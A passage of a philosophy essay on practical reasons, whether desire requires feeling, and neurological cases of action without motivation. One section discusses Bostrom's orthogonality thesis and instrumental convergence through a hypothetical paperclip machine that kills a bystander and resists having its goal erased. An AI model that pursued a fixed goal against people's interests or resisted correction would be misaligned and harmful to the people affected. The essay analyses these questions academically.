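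Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, lays out the argument from freedom. Its premise is that when we deliberate, we have to regard ourselves as free of our natural inclinations. Its conclusion is that the categorical imperative is the fundamental principle of a free will, and that a free choice is a moral choice. But Ally argues that the moral law does not follow logically from the freedom of deliberation.

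The example of the paperclip machine suggests where the derivation breaks down. The machine's principle is to do whatever yields the most paperclips. This principle covers every situation and unifies the machine's conduct more than most people's principles unify theirs. The machine could also will that everyone follow the principle, since that would mean more paperclips, and it wouldn't object if others melted it down for wire. Kant's test might still exclude some of its plans, such as making false promises, because false promises work only where people generally trust promises. But pouring concrete over a sleeping woman works just as well no matter how many others do it. To rule this out, Korsgaard needs something like Kant's further demand that we never treat people merely as means, and it is much harder to show that a being must accept this demand in order to act.

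David Enoch argued in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) that the strategy would fail even if the derivation worked. He imagined a being that is told it can't be an agent without accepting certain principles. It replies that it is happy to be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without those commitments. Even if playing chess requires trying to checkmate your opponent, this gives someone a reason to try for checkmate only if she has a reason to play chess. Enoch thought that constitutivists similarly need to show that we have a reason to be agents.

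Constitutivists have replied that a chess player can stop playing, whereas anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already doing what agents do. Enoch was not persuaded, because being unable to quit a game does not by itself give anyone a reason to play it well. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that agents can have genuine reasons because of what agency is, even if there is no reason to be an agent. This seems right as far as it goes, since parents have reasons to look after their children whether or not they had any reason to become parents.

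This does not help the bystander, though. If being an agent involves accepting the moral law, the machine is a shmagent, and reasons grounded in agency do not apply to it. If being an agent involves only setting ends and taking the means to them, the machine does both well, but being an agent gives it no reason not to pour the concrete. In either case, understanding Korsgaard's argument would not motivate the machine to act differently.

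### Parfit on reasons as facts

Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), rejected the idea that reasons depend on what the agent wants. He thought reasons are facts that count in favour of things. A woman might know that she will be in agony tomorrow unless she takes a pill now, yet have no desire to avoid the agony even after ideal deliberation. A theory like Williams's implies that she has no reason to take the pill. Parfit found this unbelievable, because what the agony would be like is surely a reason to avoid it.

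Williams's theory ties her reasons to what can move her now. A defender could point out that tomorrow she will desperately want the pain to stop, but the theory would have to change to take account of future desires. The defender would then need to explain why her own future desires give her reasons while other people's do not.

Parfit can accept that reasons explain actions. When somebody sees that a fact counts in favour of an action and acts in response, the fact helps to explain what she did. But he denied that counting in favour *consists* in any power to motivate. The difficulty with his view is that it requires truths about reasons that are not truths about psychology or any other part of nature, and an account of how people come to know them. Parfit thought these truths were no more problematic in this respect than those of mathematics.

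If Parfit is right, the bystander's death counts heavily against pouring the concrete, however many paperclips are at stake. A flood has no reason to spare her because it cannot respond to reasons, and the same might be true of a machine that can only calculate how its actions affect the number of paperclips. But if the machine can understand that some facts count for or against what it does, it has a decisive reason to spare her. Recognising this reason could motivate it to spare her, though Parfit's theory doesn't guarantee that it would. If the machine recognised the reason and carried on pouring, it would be irrational, but this wouldn't make it less effective at producing paperclips.

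### The orthogonality thesis

Paperclip machines come from the literature on the dangers of advanced AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) used one to illustrate his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it does not imply that they are all equally likely or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they intended.

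Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence keeps him out of most of the dispute about reasons. He discusses a character of Parfit's who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand, since the man could still be excellent at planning.

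The thesis would follow easily if Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate, because knowledge alone would then never give anyone a goal. Bostrom says the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them. It might also reach any level of intelligence without acquiring those beliefs, or be so alien that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires. He adds that fully grasping moral facts may require a faculty other than skill at planning.

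A forum post, *The domain of orthogonality*, objects that if moral truths motivate everyone who grasps them, they rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows. This is a good objection to the reply about overriding desires. A machine that grasped such truths and poured the concrete anyway would have a moral aim as well as a stronger aim of making paperclips, so nothing could understand morality and want *only* paperclips, though the bystander would be no safer. Bostrom's other replies depend on whether a machine could know nearly everything and hold no moral beliefs. To predict people, it would have to know what they consider wrong, but it could know this without considering anything wrong itself. So Bostrom's thesis does not need Hume's view of motivation, provided that moral insight is not part of intelligence as Bostrom defines it.

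### The debate since 2012

Some critics reject that definition. Müller and Cannon argued in 2022 that humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a machine that surpasses humans in general intelligence should be able to ask this too. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that being able to reconsider a goal doesn't give a machine a motive to change it. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips might write better papers on ethics than any human philosopher and still have no interest in giving up that goal, since it would then make fewer paperclips.

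But people sometimes change their final goals, and Dung has to explain why a machine wouldn't. He suggests that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise, or that humans and machines differ in this respect. Williams's account of deliberation offers a better explanation. A woman who gives up an ambition for her children cared about both, and she judged the ambition by how it affected them. A machine with only one final goal has nothing to weigh against it. The argument therefore applies less clearly to a machine with many goals, which could question some of them in light of others.

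*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the orthogonality thesis and calls the missing ability "wisdom", meaning the ability to ask whether anyone should pursue a given goal. Intelligence is the ability to optimise for that goal. The distinction is useful, but a wise machine would still need a standard by which making paperclips could turn out not to be worthwhile. If it cares only about paperclips, that standard would have to come from pure practical reason or from the kind of facts Parfit believed in.

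Dung's reply also relies on the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent who drops a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the goal it dropped. This is convincing when a goal just lapses, but less so when a machine arranges today for somebody to erase its goal tomorrow, since today it still wants paperclips and knows that fewer will be made as a result. Dung's reply would still work with the weaker claim that a machine that wants only paperclips has no motive to stop wanting them.

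In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin grants for the sake of argument the thesis that an intelligent agent could have any goal, but questions what follows from it. He asks what it takes for an action to *promote* a goal, and argues that neither of the main answers supports the claim that agents with almost any goal will find the same dangerous means useful. His argument doesn't show that the machine would care about the bystander, but it bears on how often such machines would have a reason to harm anyone.

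Häggström pointed out in 2018 that if there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could presumably discover them, and that if judging that one ought to do something always motivates one to do it, the superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgement motivates. He notes that realists are probably less likely than others to hold the second view, so fewer philosophers will hold both than the figures suggest.

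Dung answers that a necessary link between judgement and motivation restricts what we may *call* a moral judgement. Philosophers who believe in the link usually admit that a professor could write excellent papers on ethics and be completely unmoved by the conclusions, but they say that such people do not really judge that they ought to do anything. They would say the same of a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills. Dung's answer works, but it means that a superintelligence could lack moral knowledge in the full sense, which is close to Bostrom's own suggestion that such knowledge requires more than intelligence.

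Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral truths with theorems, which humans and machines can prove equally well. She also insists that recognising an obligation doesn't guarantee acting on it, since free agents can do wrong. Yet she concludes that an AI that is a genuine moral agent would depart from its designers' values only where those values were objectively mistaken. This doesn't follow if an agent can know what it ought to do and still not do it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) suggests that a moral intention, a commitment to act for a moral reason that needs no feeling behind it, might link knowing an obligation to acting on it. A machine with that intention could act on the moral truths it knew, but knowing them would not by itself give it the intention.

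Another group of objections concerns how intelligence develops. Peter Railton argued in 2020 that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may depend on each other, and pointed to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung thinks this argument, like Müller and Cannon's, confuses moral reasoning with moral motivation. That seems too quick, because Railton was writing about responsiveness. If the training that makes a system generally intelligent also tends to make it care about people, paperclip machines could be possible but very unlikely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and rejects the orthogonality thesis, because what organisms learn depends on what they need to survive and flourish. But meeting one organism's needs can harm another, as a tapeworm harms its host. At most, the argument shows that intelligence requires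 some values, which may not be ones that keep bystanders safe.

Dung thinks that current methods support Bostrom's view, because developers can train systems to become very good at earning almost any kind of reward, including a meaningless score in a video game. He leaves open whether they could use equally arbitrary rewards to train a system to handle the full range of real-world tasks. If they could not, general ability would somewhat limit which goals a machine could have, but those goals might still include ones that are bad for people.

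## Whether a desire must be felt

Smith's argument shows that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, and so has a desire in the thin sense. Many people would say that wanting something takes much more than this. A child who says she wants a dog is not reporting a tendency to take steps toward owning one. If wanting involves feeling, something could pursue a goal very skillfully without wanting anything.

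### Three accounts of desire

On the most common account, a desire is a disposition to act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, Ines counts as wanting to be in Berlin by two because she will take the train if she believes it gets there in time and will look for another way to get there if she believes it doesn't. A being that felt nothing would still have desires as long as its beliefs guided its actions towards outcomes in the same way.

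Smithies and Weiss argue in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action* that to want something for its own sake is to feel attracted to it or averse to its absence, or to be disposed to feel this way. They call these desires basic and explain other desires in terms of them. Someone who takes cod liver oil for her joints need not feel attracted to the oil. She wants it because she has a basic desire to avoid joint pain and believes the oil will help. On this affective account, a being that could feel neither attraction nor aversion would have no basic desires, and therefore no desires of any kind.

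The affective account refers to dispositions because of an objection Smith raised in *The Moral Problem*. He argued that desires cannot be feelings in the way sensations are, because they persist even when the person feels nothing. A father still wants his daughter to recover while he is absorbed in a crossword. Smith also pointed out that people make mistakes about what they want. In his 1987 article, a man sincerely says he wants to be a great musician, but loses all interest in music when his ambitious mother dies. It seems that he wanted only to please her.

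Smithies and Weiss accept that a desire can persist without being felt. They can say that the father's desire is a standing disposition that produces feelings when he thinks about his daughter. They can also explain the musician, who may have mistaken his pleasure at the thought of his mother's pride for pleasure at the thought of playing well. So Smith's objections refute the view that a desire is a feeling, but they leave open whether every desire must be able to produce one.

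Defenders of the affective account also have to say which feeling a desire produces, and when. The philosopher Galen Strawson suggested that a desire produces pleasure when you believe you have got what you wanted. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, objects with the case of Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport again but stops caring once she is sure that she will, or won't, get the chance. Smithies therefore identifies desiring something with a disposition to feel pleasure in it when you imagine having it. This has the odd consequence that an animal that enjoys its food but cannot imagine absent food has likes and dislikes but no desires.

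Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) starts instead from the neuroscience of reward. On the standard picture, as Lauria and Deonna describe it, an animal anticipates a reward such as a banana, its brain compares the expected reward with the one it gets, and the animal adapts its behaviour accordingly. For Schroeder, to want something is to represent it in a way that makes it a reward for this kind of learning. Desire commonly causes pleasure and action but does not consist in them. He holds that a desire can exist in a creature that "cannot, by its nature, move or ..." (quoted in Heathwood 2019, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*). So a being without feeling can have desires if it learns in this way. His view also implies that a being that pursued goals would want nothing if no outcome ever served as a reward for it.

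### Radio Man

Warren Quinn described a man in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off, unless something more important gets in the way. The man, whom philosophers now call Radio Man, doesn't want to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thought this state might explain why he turns on a particular radio, but "it does not make the act sensible". If desires are dispositions to act, Radio Man wants the radios to be on.

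Smithies and Weiss are careful not to make his behaviour a reflex. He will enter a room because he believes that there are radios inside, and stay out if he believes that somebody has wired them to explosives. They say outright that his actions are intentional. They also concede that an "affective zombie", a creature with no affective experience whatsoever, could have states that move it exactly as our feelings move us. But they deny that such states are desires, and they use Radio Man to show why:

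1. Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios.
2. If he had a basic desire to turn them on, it would give him a reason to do so.
3. He therefore has no basic desire to turn them on. Since he isn't turning them on as a means to anything else, he has no desire to do it at all.
4. What he lacks is any disposition to feel attracted to turning them on, because nothing else could supply the missing reason.

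The argument is about normative reasons, specifically what it makes sense for a person to do given the information he has. Unlike Williams, Smithies and Weiss would say that the man who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink it, because drinking it is rational given what he has reason to believe. A reason also need not be good enough to act on. They are asking whether Radio Man has any reason at all, from his point of view, to turn on a radio.

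They argue that Radio Man has no reason to turn on the radio by relying on what they call the reflective access constraint: a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection alone, that she has one. Suppose Radio Man stops halfway across a room and asks himself why he is going to turn on the radio. He doesn't feel like listening to it or enjoy flicking switches, and he isn't doing anyone a favour. It would be rational for him to conclude that nothing counts in favour of turning it on, so according to the constraint he has no reason to do it. If he felt drawn to the idea of a radio playing, he could notice this by introspection, judge that the feeling counts slightly in favour of turning the radio on, and conclude that he had some reason to do so.

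Smithies and Weiss defend the constraint mainly by arguing that without it, a person could have good reason to do something while rationally believing that she had none. It could then be rational to act against one's own view of what is rational, which they think is always a fault. They also appeal to a case of Ned Block's about belief. An imaginary patient sees nothing in part of his visual field, but unconscious vision gives him reliable hunches about what is there. They judge that he has no reason to believe these hunches until he learns that they are reliable.

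One objection is that the constraint asks too much of infants and animals, which cannot reflect on their reasons. Smithies and Weiss reply that it requires only that the evidence support a belief about one's reasons, even if one cannot form that belief. For example, Dr Watson may have the same evidence against Moriarty as Sherlock Holmes, and so the same reason to suspect him, even though only Holmes can work it out.

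The constraint may add little to Quinn's original judgement. Smithies and Weiss argue on two grounds that Radio Man's disposition fails to meet it. The first is that he could find out about the disposition only by observing his own behaviour. But people usually know what they are trying to do without watching themselves, and a man who plans his route around radios presumably knows that he is trying to get them turned on. The second is that being disposed to do something does not count in favour of doing it. This is plausible, but Quinn had already said it. Someone who thinks that having a goal always gives an agent some reason to pursue it will say that Radio Man can find that reason by reflecting.

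The premise that basic desires give reasons is also controversial. Parfit would have rejected it, because on his view Radio Man could want the radios on without having any reason to turn them on. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, rejects the other premise. He is inclined to say that Radio Man wants to turn on radios and has at least some reason to do it, though not an especially good one. Quinn himself wasn't sure whether the man had a desire.

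Smithies and Weiss defend their premise by appealing to the ordinary idea that desires both move people to act and make it reasonable for them to act. They see no reason to define desire only by its power to move people. They also accept the awkward consequence that Davidson's man with a yen to drink paint has some reason to drink it, although his reason not to make himself sick is much stronger. Many people will think the yen gives him no reason at all, and they should not be convinced by the argument from Radio Man.

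Even if the argument works, it does not show that Radio Man never acts for a reason in the sense that matters for explaining action. His motivating reason for crossing the room is that there is a radio on the other side, though he has no justification for crossing it. The argument that Tom's booking program cannot act for a reason because it feels nothing works only if "desire" means the same thing throughout. But Smith's argument that action requires desire concerns thin desires, while Smithies and Weiss's argument that desire requires feeling concerns states that justify what people do.

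In his later paper, Smithies denies that every action requires a desire. He discusses a man who does his duty because it is right and takes no pleasure in the thought of doing it. Smithies is willing to say that this man has no desire to do his duty and that his belief moves him. Smith would reply that the man has a goal and therefore a desire. They disagree about what to call the man's state, but both think that he acts.

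### Other views of what Radio Man lacks

Quinn thought that Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios because he doesn't think that doing so leads to something good. Smithies and Weiss object that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food without having any thoughts about value. People can also have reasons that conflict with their judgements. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help Jim escape from slavery, even though Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in. If Radio Man came to believe, without any grounds, that it was good for radios to be on, he would still have no reason to turn them on.

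If a blow to the head gave Radio Man a warm feeling towards radios, Smithies and Weiss would say that he now had a reason, even though the feeling would be as groundless as the belief. They compare feelings of attraction to perception, which gives us reasons to believe things without needing reasons itself, whereas beliefs need support. Chalmers replies that some beliefs about value might be justified without support from other beliefs, as many philosophers think basic mathematical beliefs are. This doesn't help Radio Man, whose imagined belief is arbitrary, but it does undermine the claim that *only* feelings can be the starting point for justification.

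Other philosophers agree with Quinn that desire involves seeing something good in its object, but deny that this takes a judgement. According to Lauria and Deonna, Graham Oddie holds that to desire something is for it to appear good to you, and Daniel Friedrich thinks desire involves a feeling of need. Either view would explain why Radio Man seems to want nothing. In a 2011 paper, Smith proposed that what Radio Man lacks is a disposition to like it when a radio is on. Smithies and Weiss reply that people can be attracted to things they will not enjoy, such as a retirement that bores them, and can enjoy a party they had been dreading.

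Another suggestion is that Radio Man's state is too isolated from his other concerns. Ines's wish to be in Berlin is connected with her job and her promises to colleagues, and she would drop it if the meeting moved online. Radio Man's state has few such connections, though his caution about explosives shows that it has some. We can test the suggestion by adding connections without adding feelings. Suppose he saves for a bigger house so that he can keep more radios, decides how much sleep he is willing to lose over them, and tries to persuade his neighbours to leave theirs on.

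Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, thinks that no amount of complexity of this kind would help, because turning on radios would still be pointless from the man's own perspective. Smithies may be right about the man's reasons, but it is much less clear that the man would still have no desire. Most people would say this man wants the radios on, and would think him eccentric for it. Some of the force of Quinn's example therefore seems to come from how little else we know about the man, and not just from his lack of feeling.

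### Two senses of "want"

Perhaps both sides are right because "want" has more than one meaning. Heathwood takes an example from Justin Gosling, in which a man who has been working all morning longs to go for a walk. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and the man goes to visit him with a sinking heart. Afterwards, he would say that he didn't want to visit. Someone else could argue that he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk, since nobody forced him. Heathwood thinks both statements can be true. The man wanted to visit in the behavioural sense, meaning that he was disposed to do it, but he was genuinely attracted only to the walk.

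Heathwood thinks that genuine attraction is a different way of relating to the thing desired, rather than the behavioural state with a feeling added. It involves finding the thing appealing and tending to look forward to it. The two can also differ in strength, since a person most wants whatever she would choose in the behavioural sense, whereas the strength of an attraction depends on how much its object appeals to her.

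Heathwood uses the distinction between the behavioural and attraction senses of desire to defend the theory that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. A smoker who is trying to quit spends a month fighting his cravings and succeeds. Throughout, he gets what he most wants in the behavioural sense, which is to avoid smoking, but the month is miserable. If he then died of something unrelated, he would have been better off smoking. Heathwood concludes that only desires in the attraction sense affect well-being.

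Heathwood also imagines a being that plays chess to win but finds nothing appealing. It doesn't mind losing, and it wins the way IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did. Heathwood argues that winning does this being no good, but he still describes it as having goals and trying to win. If wanting in the behavioural sense is enough for having goals and trying to achieve them, then whether a desire must be felt depends on our purpose. We need to know what someone was disposed to pursue to explain what they did, but we may need to know what attracted them to find out whether getting it was good for them.

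A sceptic could say that Gosling's visitor was moved by feeling after all, perhaps by pity or by the guilt he would have felt if he had stayed away. This may well be true of any real person, because people are seldom free of feeling, so philosophers have turned to imaginary beings that act without any feeling.

### Feeling without action

Strawson's Weather Watchers are intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet. They have thoughts, emotions and desires about the local weather, but they cannot behave in any way and are not even disposed to. A thirsty paralysed woman, by contrast, is still disposed to act, since she would reach for a glass if she could.

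If desires are dispositions to act, the Weather Watchers have no desires about the weather. This is hard to believe of creatures that dread rain and are delighted when the sky clears. One could reply that they like sunshine without wanting it. Smithies answers that if they came to believe they could bring sunshine by praying, their feelings would give them a reason to try. But this answer depends on his disputed view that desires are states that give reasons. Their dread and delight are better evidence that they have desires, and this evidence doesn't depend on his view. On Schroeder's theory, they would also have desires, provided that sunshine served as a reward in their learning.

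The Weather Watchers never move their bodies on purpose, but Chalmers considers the reply that they still perform mental actions, such as judging. If one deliberately stopped thinking about the gathering clouds, it would presumably have a disposition to do so, and on the dispositional account that disposition would count as a desire. But this desire would be about its own thoughts, and the account would still not explain its wish for sunshine. So the example is a strong objection to the claim that every desire disposes its owner to act.

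David Lewis described a madman whose pain feels just like ours but has different causes and effects. Smithies imagines him holding his hand over a flame. The madman hates the sensation as much as anyone would, but it motivates him to keep his hand there. On the dispositional account, he wants the pain to continue. Smithies says he wants it to stop, which seems a better description of someone who hates what he is feeling. Yet if the madman moves his hand closer whenever he thinks the flame is dying down, his behaviour is as responsive to his beliefs as Radio Man's, and by that standard he is acting intentionally. We can learn what he wants, in the ordinary sense, from his feelings, but we need to know his goal to predict what he will do.

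### Action without feeling

Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious creatures that perceive, think and act but, unlike the *Star Trek* characters they are named after, never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or any other affect. A Vulcan epidemiologist might judge that it is important to stop a disease, work through the night on her data, and change her method when the results show that it isn't working. She would do all this without feeling pleased at the prospect of success or worried about failure.

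Chalmers thinks such a being obviously has desires. She has goals, she believes they are worth pursuing, and she does what she thinks will achieve them. He calls her desires non-affective and says they rest on her judgements about what matters. Smithies denies that they are desires, because she isn't disposed to feel anything about the outcome. On Schroeder's theory, she has desires only if some outcomes serve as rewards that she learns from, and Chalmers's description does not settle whether any do.

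They agree that the epidemiologist is motivated, though not everyone would. Chalmers notes that Kant suggested in his lectures that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know about objects without being moved by any of them, which would make the epidemiologist impossible. Kant's suggestion is hard to defend as a claim about every possible mind. To guide behaviour towards a goal, a state has to respond to beliefs and compete with other goals, and neither is defined in terms of feeling. Chalmers adds that we do many mundane things without feeling anything about them, and that neuroscientists distinguish motivation from affect.

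Another question is whether the epidemiologist, unlike Radio Man, has good reasons for what she does. Chalmers says she does, because she judges that her work serves an important end. Smithies objects that a value judgement can only transmit justification it already has. But that may be enough. Smithies and Weiss allow that someone who sees another person suffering and feels nothing may still have a reason to help, because she has reason to believe that relieving suffering is valuable. The epidemiologist could have the same reason to stop the disease. So even by the standards of their original paper, a being without affect could act for good reasons, lacking only those that come from finding something attractive.

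This difference affects whether Vulcans matter morally for their own sake. Smithies argues that things can go well or badly for a being only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons, and that such attitudes require a capacity for pleasure or displeasure. He concludes that nothing is good or bad for a Vulcan, so it has no moral status. Chalmers thinks that a conscious creature's non-affective desires matter morally about as much as any others, and that killing a Vulcan to save an hour's travel would be monstrous.

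Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, finds both judgements somewhat compelling. He discusses David DeGrazia's example of conscious angels who have no feelings and who aim to do certain things simply because they are right. DeGrazia thinks the angels have nothing at stake, and even wonders whether "aims" is the right word. He could hold the first view without this doubt, because an angel could set out to do what is right, choose suitable means and succeed, even if success or failure made no difference to it.

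### Attraction without consciousness

In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) uses "affect" for emotions and related states that may or may not be conscious, whereas the others in this dispute have so far treated it as a kind of experience. He agrees with Heathwood that only genuine attraction matters for well-being, and he argues that attraction involves positive affect or a disposition to it. But he thinks it quite possible that affect can occur without consciousness. If so, a being could find things attractive in this sense without having any conscious experience.

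Mogensen gives the example of a driver who has lost control of her car. She concentrates so hard on not crashing that she realizes how frightened she was only when the car stops and she sees how deep her fingernails have gone into the steering wheel. A natural reply is that she felt the fear all along but paid no attention to it. Mogensen also cites experiments in which faces shown too briefly to notice affected how much people drank but not the feelings they reported. He accepts that such evidence will not persuade everyone, since the faces may have caused feelings too slight or brief to report.

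He also has a more theoretical reason. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that emotions register changes in the body, such as a faster heartbeat, and thereby track things that matter to us, such as danger or loss. Neither function obviously requires consciousness. If a theory like this turns out to be the best account of emotion, we can't conclude that emotions must be felt just because we usually feel them.

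To test whether unconscious emotions would matter, Mogensen uses Shelly Kagan's story about a planet of robots that have families and make art but, according to the best science, are not conscious. A visiting scientist is about to cut open a robot child when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would plainly be wrong to go on, because the robots have preferences that guide their behaviour. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but does not accept this explanation, since corporations arguably have such preferences too, and he writes that "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." He thinks we respond to the robots' emotions.

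He admits that the story is hard to imagine properly. Readers who picture a desperate mother will struggle to remember that she feels nothing, so their sympathy is weak evidence. Smithies and Weiss would also object that if the robot mother's attachment to her child never showed up in experience, she could not find it by introspection. Under their constraint, it therefore could not give her a reason to save the child. She might still have a reason if her evidence supported the belief that the child's life was valuable. But her attachment alone would not justify her pleading, just as Radio Man's strange state does not justify turning on a radio.

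## Evidence from people and animals on action without motivational feeling

Radio Man and the Vulcans are imaginary, so nobody can test whether they would really act. But neurologists have described patients who seem to have lost much of their motivational feeling, and psychologists have changed how hard people work for something, apparently without changing what they feel. If feeling does all the motivating, such patients should have stopped acting, and the experiments should not have changed how hard people worked.

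No instrument measures feeling directly. Researchers often use skin conductance, which is how well the skin carries electricity. It changes slightly when a person is aroused and starts to sweat. This response is evidence that the body has reacted to something, but not necessarily that the person felt anything.

### Elliot and the gambling task

Antonio Damasio described his patient Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot had a good job and a family before surgeons removed a brain tumour, along with damaged tissue in his frontal lobes. Afterwards he still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but at work he might spend an afternoon wondering whether to sort documents by date or by size. He lost his job, put his savings into ventures that failed, and went through two divorces. He described all this calmly, and told Damasio that topics he had once found moving no longer affected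 him. When Damasio's team asked him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, he thought of plenty, but said he still wouldn't know what to do.

Damasio proposes that people normally have a bodily reaction to each option they consider, a "somatic marker" that flags it as good or bad. Without these markers, Elliot could list options but could not choose well among them. He still acted on purpose when he started a business and got married, even if those choices were unwise.

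Bechara studied many patients with damage to the same region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues had ten healthy people and six patients play a card game now called the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card in two decks wins $100 and every card in the other two wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. On average, the $100 decks lose $25 a card and the $50 decks gain $25. The experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they thought was going on.

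Healthy players began to favour the better decks before they could say which strategy was best. Their skin also reacted when they were considering a risky deck, before they could say it was risky. The patients never developed this reaction and kept choosing badly, even those who had worked out which decks were bad. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious biases guide people before conscious knowledge does. If these biases are unconscious, the task is poor evidence that *felt* emotion motivates people's choices.

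Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the players knew more than the vague questions had brought out. They gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would pick if they had to stick with one. The original questions produced similar results to before. But when students given the detailed questionnaire were choosing well, they almost always knew which decks were better, and could nearly always give figures to support their view. One of the few exceptions was a student who played more or less at random.

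As Maia and McClelland acknowledge, this doesn't prove that conscious knowledge guided the choices. *Performance Under Stress*, a later study of the task, also raises the concern that their design may encourage people to calculate by asking them about the decks every ten cards. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both knowledge and skin conductance, and found that learning followed the knowledge and not the bodily signals. The argument has continued, and Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) reexamined the students' choices in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*.

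The patients' poor play may have a simpler explanation too. One of the bad decks gives nine straight $100 wins before a loss of $1,250, so players first learn to like it and then have to change their minds. Maia and McClelland report that when Fellows and Farah reshuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well overall as healthy people. In other experiments, such patients could say that a choice had stopped being profitable but kept making it. Their main problem may therefore be difficulty giving up choices that used to work. That could ruin someone's life, as it may have ruined Elliot's, but it is different from having no motivation.

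### Patients who wait for a prompt

A rarer kind of patient resembles a Vulcan more closely. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three people who did very little of their own accord after a toxic illness damaged their basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that help to start and select actions. They could move more or less normally, their intellect was intact, and they became active when somebody stimulated them. The earliest known patient of this kind, a businessman who fell ill after a wasp sting, would lie awake on his bed for hours, but could play bridge at a high level once somebody got him started. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) reports that patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is prompting them.

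Habib describes several more cases in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004). The parents of a 19-year-old woman in Corsica left her on a bench one morning to rest, and she was still sitting there after sunset. A 60-year-old professor, who used to start work at three in the morning, lost his drive within a few weeks after a series of tiny strokes. He told his doctors, "I do things just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm." He had no appetite and ate on principle. Over the next seven years he sometimes taught, and he went to board meetings but never spoke first. He never seemed bored, anxious or depressed.

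If the professor described himself accurately, he got out of bed for a reason that had nothing to do with liking it, and he is a real counterpart to Smithies's man who does his duty and takes no pleasure in the thought of it. But he may have felt more than he reported. Habib is unsure whether such patients' feelings are flat or whether they express them poorly. The professor also did far less than he used to, as one would expect if much of his earlier activity had depended on feeling.

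It is also possible that one injury took away his feelings and his initiative separately. *Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt et al., 2008) compared thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit with thirteen unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease. In one task, the patients were told how hard to squeeze a hand grip. In the other, their winnings depended on how hard they squeezed and on the sum of money on offer. The two groups followed instructions equally well, and their skin responded to the money in the same way. But only the patients with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for larger sums.

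So the patients still seem to have registered that some sums were better than others, but this did not affect their grip. If their skin responses came with some feeling about the money, that feeling did not affect their grip either, and if they did not, we can learn little about feeling from the experiment. Either way, some process between evaluating a reward and acting on it was impaired. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a profoundly apathetic patient, with damage in part of the same system, who was insensitive to reward until he received a drug that acts on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation.

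Neurologists disagree about which function the patients have lost. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues scanned seven patients and found reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex. According to Habib, Laplane concluded from this that the basal ganglia normally activate the frontal lobes in a general way. Habib thinks they specifically turn the emotional value of things into action. The patients' lack of enthusiasm might be a side effect if Laplane is right. Habib's view implies that emotional value normally leads people to act, but something else must be able to as well, because a doctor's question or a sense of duty can prompt a patient to act.

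Some brain-injured people have nearly the opposite problem to the professor's. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* explains that they can talk about their plans and know what they want to do, but can't get started. It would be strange to say they don't really want to do these things. If they also look forward to doing them, they have the motivational feeling without the action.

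### Coins and faces too brief to see

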